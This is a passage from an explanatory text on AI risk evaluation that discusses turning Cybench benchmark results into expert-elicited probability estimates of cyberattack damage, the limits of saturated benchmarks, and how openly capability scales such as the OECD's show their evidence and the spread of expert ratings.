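Experts can also turn benchmark results into probabilities instead of levels. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They argue that a model's capabilities indicate risk but don't measure it. In their pilot study, experts used information from Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, to estimate probabilities for a risk assessment. The researchers considered the method promising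 but identified several possible improvements.

An invented example shows how such estimates can work. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is

100 × 0.10 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

The experts then look at the hardest Cybench tasks that a new model can solve and estimate that criminals who use it would succeed 25% of the time, which raises the expected damage to $25 million. If the individual experts' estimates run from 15% to 40%, the expected damage could be from $15 million to $40 million, and a regulator should see this range as well as the average.

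This design could save a lot of expert time. Once the experts have estimated a probability for each level of benchmark performance, testers can run a new model on the benchmark and look up the matching estimate without asking the experts again. But the estimates are useful only while the benchmark still distinguishes between models. The best models could already solve most of Cybench by the end of 2025, and models that solve every task all get the same risk estimate, even if one of them is far more dangerous. Competition tasks also leave out much of a real attack, such as staying undetected for weeks, so the experts have to rely on their own judgement for those parts.

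### Can a reader see the evidence?

A combined rating doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. Manipulation and social interaction are both rated 2 in the exposure index, but the manipulation rating came with a set of benchmark tasks, while the social interaction rating came mostly from analysing a few systems.

Each level of a scale could list the evidence behind it. The manipulation scale, for example, could show benchmark tasks beside level 2 and "expert judgement only" beside level 5, so readers would know which part to treat with caution. The OECD already does some of this. It summarises the evidence for every scale, gives more detail in a separate technical report and has opened an online collection to which researchers can submit benchmarks for review. The collection may not fill the gaps in benchmark evidence, though, since researchers can only submit tests that exist.

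Such a list also wouldn't show how the experts got from the evidence to the number. They all knew that GPT-4o was good at many languages and bad at reasoning, and they decided that this merited a 3. Other experts with the same evidence might have chosen a 2. AIFS published the spread of individual ratings in its numeracy study, so readers could see that the average concealed two opposing groups. If the OECD did the same for the indicators, readers could see whether nearly all the experts chose 3 for language or the group split evenly.
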